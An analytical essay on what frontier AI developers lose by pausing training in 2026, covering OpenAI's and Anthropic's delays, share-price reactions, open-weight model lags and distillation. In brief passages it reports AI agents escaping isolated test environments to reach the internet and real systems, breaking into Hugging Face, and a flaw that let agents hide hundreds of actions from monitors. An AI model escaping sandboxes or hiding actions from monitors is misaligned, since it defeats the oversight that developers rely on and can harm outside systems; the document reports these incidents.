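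The delay could also have been longer than the pauses. On 18 August OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. After the September incident, it decided not to resume training the model involved, and so lost at least some of the work done on it. OpenAI has not published how far that training had got, so the loss could be anything from a minor experiment to a large part of a planned product.

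OpenAI's restraint was only partly unilateral, because its closest rival, Anthropic, later held back too. In mid-August Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had paused some training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). PYMNTS, by contrast, portrayed Meta as accelerating while OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI would probably have lost more if Anthropic had trained at full speed throughout, so its experience may understate what a developer loses by holding back alone.

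The comparison also depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had kept training. During the September halt, the company set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. In a separate review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. If OpenAI had kept training with such flaws in place, another break-in might have forced a longer stop on worse terms. That possibility lowers P and makes the true loss from pausing smaller than the lost time suggests.

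OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED, so the total time lost to repeated pauses may matter more than the time lost to any one. The first two pauses added up to as much as 25 days within about three months. At that rate, the company would lose up to 100 days of frontier training a year, which is about as long as the gap of a few months that Amodei estimates usually separates American developers.

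## Anthropic delays its next model in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" and estimated how far apart the leading developers are. Readers can use those estimates to judge whether six weeks is a lot, but the effect on Anthropic's sales will take much longer to appear.

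### What Anthropic had promised before

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document about the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

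That condition makes sense for a company worried about P − S. A developer well ahead of its rivals can pause for a while and keep its lead, but one level with them falls behind at once. However, the change also removed the commitment where it would have mattered most, because a company hardly needs a promise to make it pause when it has little to lose.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, co-written by co-founder Jack Clark, argued that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, whose author thought that at least one never would. An actor that would stop if everyone else did has the preferences of a stag hunter, valuing mutual restraint (R) above continuing while the others stop (T). But claiming those preferences requires no sacrifice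 until the others accept.

Anthropic did hold back some work that summer. During cybersecurity tests, four of its models got into real computer systems after a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic said on 31 August that the pause had lasted several weeks. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down.

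The November delay went further than the February policy required. Amodei believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked a significant lead when it delayed. He also said no security incident had prompted the decision.

### What the company held back in November

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining "from November to January". The delay could last from six weeks, the stated minimum, to about 13 weeks, if the company had planned to start on 1 November and now starts at the end of January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safety work was not good enough by then.

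In its prospectus of 26 October, the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone who has them can use to run a copy. By 30 November the delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei said it was also meant to improve alignment.

Protecting the weights is partly in Anthropic's commercial interest. A rival that steals them gets the results of an expensive training run for almost nothing, so six weeks of security work may preserve some of the lead that Anthropic loses by delaying. Even a developer that cared nothing for safety would have reason to protect valuable models. To that extent the delay was an ordinary business investment, and the prospectus would have had to mention it anyway.

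The hold on new releases could be more expensive. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse, improve. It started from a strong position, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and, to vetted organisations only, Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, head of product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile news article, cites people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI as saying that both companies have far more capable models that they consider too dangerous to release. If that is true, Anthropic is giving up sales of a product it has already paid to develop, and the loss grows each month the hold lasts.

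The company probably loses less from the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with capabilities research, which Amodei calls an experiment. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. A company that finished four such models a year would work with slightly worse tools for 56 days of that year. The loss would be larger if each new model were much better at research than the last, but the wait would also matter most for safety in that case.

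The company has also moved staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had left the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams for alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. They won't necessarily go back when pretraining starts, so this could slow Anthropic's research for much longer than six weeks. But some of their new work also makes the company's products better. They are improving the data and training environments that shape a model's behaviour, and customers pay for models that follow instructions.

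### How much six weeks is worth

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points in six weeks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic says that this roughly doubles every four months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.27 in six weeks. With a six-week delay, a developer that would have had a model capable of ten-hour tasks would have one capable of eight-hour tasks instead.

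The table applies the same rates to the gaps that Amodei describes, taking "a few months" as three.

| Interval | ECI points | Growth in time horizon | Share used up by a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 1.27 times | |
| Three months, between American developers | 3.8 | 1.7 times | 46% |
| Six months, ahead of Chinese models | 7.5 | 2.8 times | 23% |
| Twelve months, ahead of Chinese models | 15 | 8 times | 12% |

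Amodei's description therefore fits American rivals well and Chinese rivals less well. An independent estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, near the short end of his range. By that estimate, a six-week delay would use up roughly a fifth of the American lead, and four or five in a row would use up all of it if nothing else changed.

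A six-week delay is also nearly as long as a developer usually stays at the top of the ECI, which is about seven weeks by Epoch's count. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have held first place for seven weeks, until a rival's next release. If it arrives six weeks late and the rival keeps to its schedule, Anthropic leads for only one week.

However, the delay will probably make the model better, because a pretraining run uses the methods and data available when it begins, and a January start can include whatever Anthropic's researchers learn in the meantime. According to the Russian magazine Profile, Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost progress. If it recovered a third, the effective delay would be four weeks and the loss about 1.2 ECI points.

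These conversions also assume that progress continues at its recent average rate. METR found that Anthropic's models have lately been improving roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the ECI sped up by as much, six weeks of progress would be about 3.5 points. Six weeks would still be the same share of the gap if the gap remained three months.

Anthropic had already been through a longer delay that year, when it held back its Mythos models from February to June. By Amodei's estimate, this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Yet during those months Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, and its sales more than doubled in the second quarter. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after OpenAI released a strong competitor, and a bigger lead might have been worth more then. Still, a company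 can evidently lose much of its technical lead without losing its customers, at least while its existing products are good and demand is rising quickly.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit for the financial loss. Its run rate rose by about $10 billion in October. At that pace, a six-week delay to the entire business would leave it short by about $14 billion of annualized revenue, or nearly $1.2 billion a month. The true figure is probably much lower, because existing models would bring in a lot of that growth anyway. None of the loss would show up yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes from the prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. Even a model that Anthropic had started in November would therefore probably have gone on sale in 2027.

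### What investors and customers made of it

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The rise is very weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to badly hurt the company.

Investors already knew about the delay, because the prospectus had disclosed it more than three weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November. The first buyers could therefore take it into account when they decided what to pay. On 30 November they learned that the delay was at least six weeks, not just more than one month, that it was also meant to improve alignment, and that Amodei wanted a law to slow everyone down. Some investors may have liked the proposed law, which would hold back Anthropic's American rivals too.

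Anthropic's share price was also volatile before the essay came out. The company sold its shares at $83, and they gained more than a third on their first day. They then fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile. By the last close before the announcement they had risen 24% in a few days, to $91.88, without any news of a delay. The 15.9% rise on the day the chief executive published his essay could easily have been more of the same volatility.

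Index funds may also have pushed up the price, because they had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and 11% by early afternoon, and the rest of the gain came before the close. That pattern fits index funds buying late in the day, but it also fits investors gradually coming to view the essay more favorably.

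The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. If the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as Profile reports, the day's gain was worth about $260 billion, more than three times the company's annualized revenue. It is hard to see how a six-week delay could add that much value. At most, the price suggests that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Customers' spending could be a more direct measure, but a single day of it has similar problems. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account, makes it easy to see spending move from one AI developer to another. But its users can switch unusually easily, and large companies often buy directly from the developer. People trying a new model, or one big customer running a large job, can also shift the day's totals. Spending also falls when a developer cuts its prices, even if customers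 use its models just as much.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index compiled by Artificial Analysis. Coding is Anthropic's most important market, so any move by customers toward Google in late November could be a response to Neon, which came out 12 days before Amodei's essay. The delay gave customers no immediate reason to leave, because the Claude models they were using had not changed.

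A better test than the share price would compare Anthropic's growth before and after the date when the next model would otherwise have gone on sale, since this would cover the period in which the company could lose money from the delay. Outsiders would have to guess that date, and by then Google and OpenAI will have released other models that also affect Anthropic's sales.

### Publicity, regulation and Google

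Some critics doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. Tech Trenches points out that the company presented the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. One user on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. If so, Anthropic lost nothing through restraint, because the model would have been late anyway.

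The timing of the prospectus counts somewhat against that. Anthropic reported the delay in October, before the planned start, and described it as a choice made for security. A company might know by then that it was going to be late, but giving investors a false reason would expose it to legal action. For the same reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The publicity also doesn't settle how much Anthropic lost by the delay, since a company can make a real sacrifice and then advertise it. The advertising would reduce the net loss if it brought in customers or recruits.

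Other critics see an attempt at regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large laboratories could shut out newcomers through rules that only they can afford to follow. Amodei wants mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could easily pay for all of that. Tech Trenches adds that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October was much weaker than these proposals. It would have let a court halt a model only if the model was about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and it would have overridden some state rules.

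If these critics are right, Anthropic accepted the six-week delay partly to promote rules that would hold back competitors. Its loss would then look smaller than that of a company expecting nothing in return. But the return is very uncertain. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, and in September President Trump had dismissed the call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The speed limit would also bind Anthropic, which may rely on AI for its own research more than most of its rivals do. If so, a rule that slows AI-assisted research would hurt Anthropic more than those rivals.

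Critics also complain that the delay helps Google, which has shown no sign of slowing down. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. If Google continues at full speed, the delay gives it six more weeks to win over developers.

Anthropic could lose customers during the delay, because developers switch quickly when a better coding tool appears, as many did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. That willingness to switch also limits the damage, since customers who leave can come back when Anthropic has a better model. The loss would last longer if Google used the time to sign long contracts, or if its AI systems were speeding up its own research enough to turn six weeks into a growing lead. A growing lead would be more serious for Anthropic than the contracts, and it would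 not show up in the first weeks of sales or share prices.

### Whether one company's restraint changes the others

A lone pause could also make up for its disadvantages by making rivals more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few recruits have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

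The best recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised within days to match it. Later that month, the White House persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends similar steps. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments but observes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

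A delay is harder for other companies to copy than admitting a few evaluators, because it costs more. A company can admit evaluators and still release its next model on time. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. OpenAI set no threshold, date or means of enforcement, as Tech Trenches notes, and did not announce a matching delay. Since the two statements appeared on the same day, OpenAI's was presumably not a response to Amodei's.

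Thezvi also doubts that the influence runs in only one direction. Anthropic builds ever more capable models partly so that others will pay attention to its example, but those models also give its rivals a reason to go faster. Amodei admits the tension, but says that a leading company has more power to get others to improve, though a company that isn't leading can also do so to some extent. Thezvi counts that concession against him, because if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less need to race for first. The evidence from recruiting is also hard to interpret, because candidates who want to work at Anthropic know that it values safety and may name a safety practice as their reason for joining even if it didn't decide the matter.

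The more a pause hurts the actor, the more it has to influence the rival to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, with R = 10, T = 7 and P = 4, if there is only a 10% chance that the rival would hold back when the actor races, the actor should hold back if doing so raises that chance to at least 19% when S = 3, or 62% when S = −5. A short delay that does little damage is therefore worth trying even if it sways rivals only slightly, but a full stop by a company without a lead makes sense on these grounds only if rivals are very likely to follow.

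A delay that costs a company little is probably also less persuasive. A company that gave up billions of dollars to stop training would convince many people that it had seen something alarming, because few companies would do that for publicity. The decision would be more convincing if outside evaluators had examined the evidence and other developers had found the same problem in their own models. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the November delay, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day. Rivals could easily conclude that Anthropic was being careful, or wanted to look careful, and that they had no urgent reason to follow.

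All four of Google's releases came before Amodei's essay, so they don't show how the company will respond. They did come after his September appeal, though, and the last, Neon, also came after the prospectus disclosed the delay. If Google, Meta or xAI now postponed a large training run and gave similar reasons, that would be better evidence of influence than another company's general statement in favour of caution.

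## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A developer that holds back for long enough becomes a follower, and the AI industry already has several. The easiest to measure are the companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China make many of the strongest ones, and Meta and Amazon in the United States have released others. The best open-weight models have nearly always trailed the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. These companies did not fall behind by pausing, so they are an imperfect guide to what a developer loses by pausing. But they do show how long a capable company takes to match what a rival has already achieved.

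### Lag and score gap

A lag is the time between the leader and a follower reaching the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it on the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. The top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

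The score gap, which is the difference between the two models' scores on the same day, can give a very different impression from the lag. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It scored 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi, while Kimi's lag had grown only from 64 days to 69. The change is easier to see on the Intelligence Index, a separate scale for comparing current models. In late October the leader had 58 points and Kimi had 46, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. About a month later Fable 5.2 had 65 and Kimi had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The score gap had grown by half, from 12 points to 18, while the lag had grown only by the number of days that had passed.

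The score gap matters to a customer choosing a model today, but an actor considering a pause wants to know how long it would take to recover. The lag is a closer measure of that, although it only shows how long ago the frontier reached Kimi's level. Nobody knows yet when an open-weight model will reach 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value, and an average over all days will be longer. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. Moonshot itself was at most 56 days behind, because Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi by 27 October, before the weights were public. The release date of the weights matters more to someone who wants to download them.

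### Measurements on broad tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval of 0 to 14. There was no gap for part of 2024, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

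Epoch AI estimated the lag again for January to May 2026 and found an average of four months, with a score gap of 8 points. This time, for each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the method changed and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval.

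Epoch's rule for when an open-weight model has caught up is also generous. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Roughly, an open-weight model might plausibly match the leader's old level after four months and probably does after six.

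The 8-point score gap fits the longer figure better. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's measure, so the gap equals almost seven months of progress. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Estimates based on Artificial Analysis scores are mostly in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag of the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat all earlier open-weight models. The lags ran from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The latest, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, was 3.4 months, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at the time. Raschka's release-day figures for several well-known models run from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

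Some people concluded from data like this that the lag was about to disappear. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. By Raschka's count, the lag on 3 December was 93 days. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could instead grow to nine months, partly because Chinese developers are finding it harder to get chips.

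Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against fitting a single trend line. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on the benchmarks people cared about then. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the current era of agents, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 surpassed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which model is used as the starting point. The
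 catch-up time also measures only how long it takes to match an era's first model, and the leaders have usually released several better ones by then.

### Lags in cyberattack skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared how well open-weight and closed models carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

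AISI's two kinds of cyber test give different estimates of the gap. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

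The table shows how much a single model's lag depends on the test. The first row uses yaroslavvb's figures and the other two use AISI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broad intelligence index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Long simulated cyberattack | almost 7 months | more than 7 months |

DeepSeek's model had the shortest lag that yaroslavvb recorded. But in the long simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model at cyberattacks even at release.

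Other evaluators agree that open-weight models are still behind. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's longer lag would make sense if those jumps are harder to match, but the two organisations use different tests, so comparing their figures does not reliably show whether the lag has grown.

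### Why the true lag is probably longer

Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model much more useful by training it on tasks that resemble the test, which is easy when the test is public. In August 2026 GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, the same model was half a year behind the frontier on Epoch's broader cyber measure.

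A 2026 comparison posted on an online forum used 17 benchmarks to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each benchmark, it recorded when a closed model and an open-weight model first passed the same score, which gave about 110 usable pairs. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. If the private benchmarks give the more accurate estimate, the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

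That factor may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models so that the models' developers don't see the questions. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI had some access to one of these tests, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach high scores early. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to have had a lucky run, which favours closed models if evaluators test more of them. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves.

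Still, other evidence points the same way. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it moved 60% of the index to private tests or tests with held-out answers. The lead of closed models widened from 3 points to 12, though some of that could be due to the new mix of subjects. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open-weight models had not matched o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the popular benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used, a DeepSeek model had matched o1 in 8.5 months.

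Another reason the true lag may be longer is that leaders often have better models than the ones on sale. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, the delay before the public got Claude Fable 5 was 114 days. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 came out, which would be 289 days after Anthropic had finished training. (Amazon presumably also finished Ergo some time before releasing it, so the fair figure is lower.)

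When a leader withholds a finished model for safety reasons, followers appear to catch up, even if the leader is using the model internally and its research has not slowed. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026, so lags from that year probably make the followers look closer than they were.

Tests also stop measuring the leader's progress once the best models approach the maximum score, so followers appear to catch up. Today's hard tests are unreliable for ranking old models, because weak models all score near the bottom and their order is partly chance. yaroslavvb had to leave out Solar Mini, a 2024 model, because the current index ranked it above open-weight models that were clearly stronger.

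A model can match another's score and still be less useful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. Conversely, a bank that needs a model only for financial research may not care which one leads overall. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

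The evidence suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by about three to six months on broad public tests and perhaps six to ten on private tests and long tasks. It is much less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In yaroslavvb's analysis, the lag peaked around December 2024 and then shrank, while in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

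### What a short lag means for a developer that stops

If rivals overtook a leading developer during a pause, the record of open-weight followers suggests that within several months of resuming it could reach the level those rivals had when the pause ended. It might get there faster than Moonshot or Z.ai would, since it would probably have more chips and money. This strengthens the case for restraint, because a pause need not leave a developer stuck at an old level.

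But a paused developer's rivals would have kept advancing in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.2 came out five days later. Apart from a period in 2024, open-weight models have reached one frontier level after another for more than three years without taking the lead. Some of their progress comes from copying the leaders, which a paused developer could rely on only if its rivals released or sold models worth copying.

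Followers can attract many users. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice what OpenAI handled for developers at the end of March. But followers charge much less. In AISI's tests, a task that both models could reliably solve cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The same comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave $12.50 and $0.28.

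A paused leader that had to match GLM-5.2's price would lose about 60% of its revenue per task even if it kept every customer. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because some customers would pay extra to stay. But developers have switched coding tools quickly, so a leader that fell three or four months behind could not count on charging frontier prices for long.

Lag figures are also a poor guide to how a pause affects research speed. If better models greatly speed up the work of building their successors, followers should fall further behind over time, so a roughly steady lag is mild evidence that no such speed-up had happened by 2026. But Moonshot's engineers can pay to use many of the leaders' models, as other programmers do, so followers may have shared in the speed-up. Followers would lose that help if the leaders kept their best models to themselves.

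### What open weights offer an actor that has paused

An actor that has stopped training can still download open-weight models that others release. It can run them on its own computers, adapt them to its own tasks and keep using them indefinitely, because nobody can withdraw a copy. AISI lists these among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to a model's parameters. In the payoff table, these benefits raise S, the payoff from holding back alone.

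How much it raises S depends on where the actor started. A state or company without a frontier model benefits at once. On 3 December 2026 it could have downloaded a model about three months behind the public frontier by Raschka's measure, or six months behind if it insisted on an American one. A leader gets nothing at first, since its own last model is better than anything it could download. The shortest lag in Raschka's and yaroslavvb's data is 64 days, and the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November is 42 days, so open weights probably would not have helped Anthropic make up for a delay of that length.

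Open-weight models matter more in a long pause. If a leader stopped for two years and open-weight developers stayed six months behind the frontier, by the end of the pause the leader could use models six months behind the frontier instead of its own two-year-old ones. Its business would still be much less secure, because anyone else could download the same models and sell the same service. If the pause also barred it from using new models for AI research, the leader would lose one of the most valuable uses of open-weight models.

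Attackers also have access to open-weight models. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI regards the lag as time for organisations with access to the strongest closed models to fix their own weaknesses before everyone has similar capabilities. An actor that pauses and loses access to those models would have to prepare with weaker ones.

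A paused actor would also depend on other companies to keep releasing the weights of their best models, and they may not. Axios reports that Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private when it launched the model in November 2026. If other developers did the same, a paused actor would keep the models it had already downloaded but would fall further behind as closed models improved.

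## How much of the catch-up depends on the leader

A leader that stops training also stops producing new models that its rivals can copy. If the rivals depend on copying, they will slow down as well, and the leader will lose less of its lead than the length of its pause suggests. The best evidence concerns Chinese developers, which American companies and officials have accused of copying on a large scale.

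Copying a model's outputs is one kind of fast following, which means catching up cheaply by using what a leader has shown, published, sold or leaked. Estimates of how much it helps range from a modest saving of effort to about half of the American lead.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight rival to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. R1 caused turmoil in the stock market, and in March 2025 the think tank CSIS said it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two" (Lim, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.*, 2025).

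thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimates that DeepSeek was really about eight months behind but had matched some important features sooner by following. The timing also helped. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still cheap, so a company with few chips could afford it. Many people thought DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million, but that figure covered just the marginal computing cost of an earlier model, V3, and they were comparing it with the entire budgets of American companies.

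Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a much bigger undertaking, with 2.8 trillion parameters when most open-weight models had stayed at around one trillion. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot argued that open-weight developers had focused on the later stages of training and neglected the size of the underlying model, so the gap to the best closed models would keep widening. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that a new design and better training recipes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as before.

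Estimates of K3's lag at release vary. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests 3 to 5 months, thezvi's best guess is 6, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives 6 to 8. Thezvi also relays AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about 8 months behind, and thinks its later training was closer to the frontier. This pattern would be expected if Moonshot had copied American models, because copying helps mostly in the later stages.

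But the White House says that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand as well as data taken from American models. If the chips explain much of K3's improvement, an American pause would slow Moonshot less.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A follower can also distill a rival's model.

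The follower collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as repairing faulty programs, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If a task takes many steps, it also saves the teacher's actions, such as which file it edited and which test it ran next. The follower then throws out bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests, and trains the student to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For a prompt x and a saved answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

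$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is small when the student gives a high probability to the token that the teacher wrote next.

The original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, trains a student model on the teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gave one word a 70% chance and another 25%, the student could learn both numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal these numbers, so a rival cannot use this method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The rival sees only the word the teacher chose and probably needs more examples to learn as much.

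The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher picks the best, and the follower trains the student on that one.

After distillation, the student still needs reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that this stage produces the real leaps in capability and that distillation mostly provides a starting point. A student that never solves a problem earns no reward, so it helps to start with one that sometimes succeeds. The student then has to learn from its own attempts, which the follower can't get from somebody else's model, and generating them takes most of the stage's computing power.

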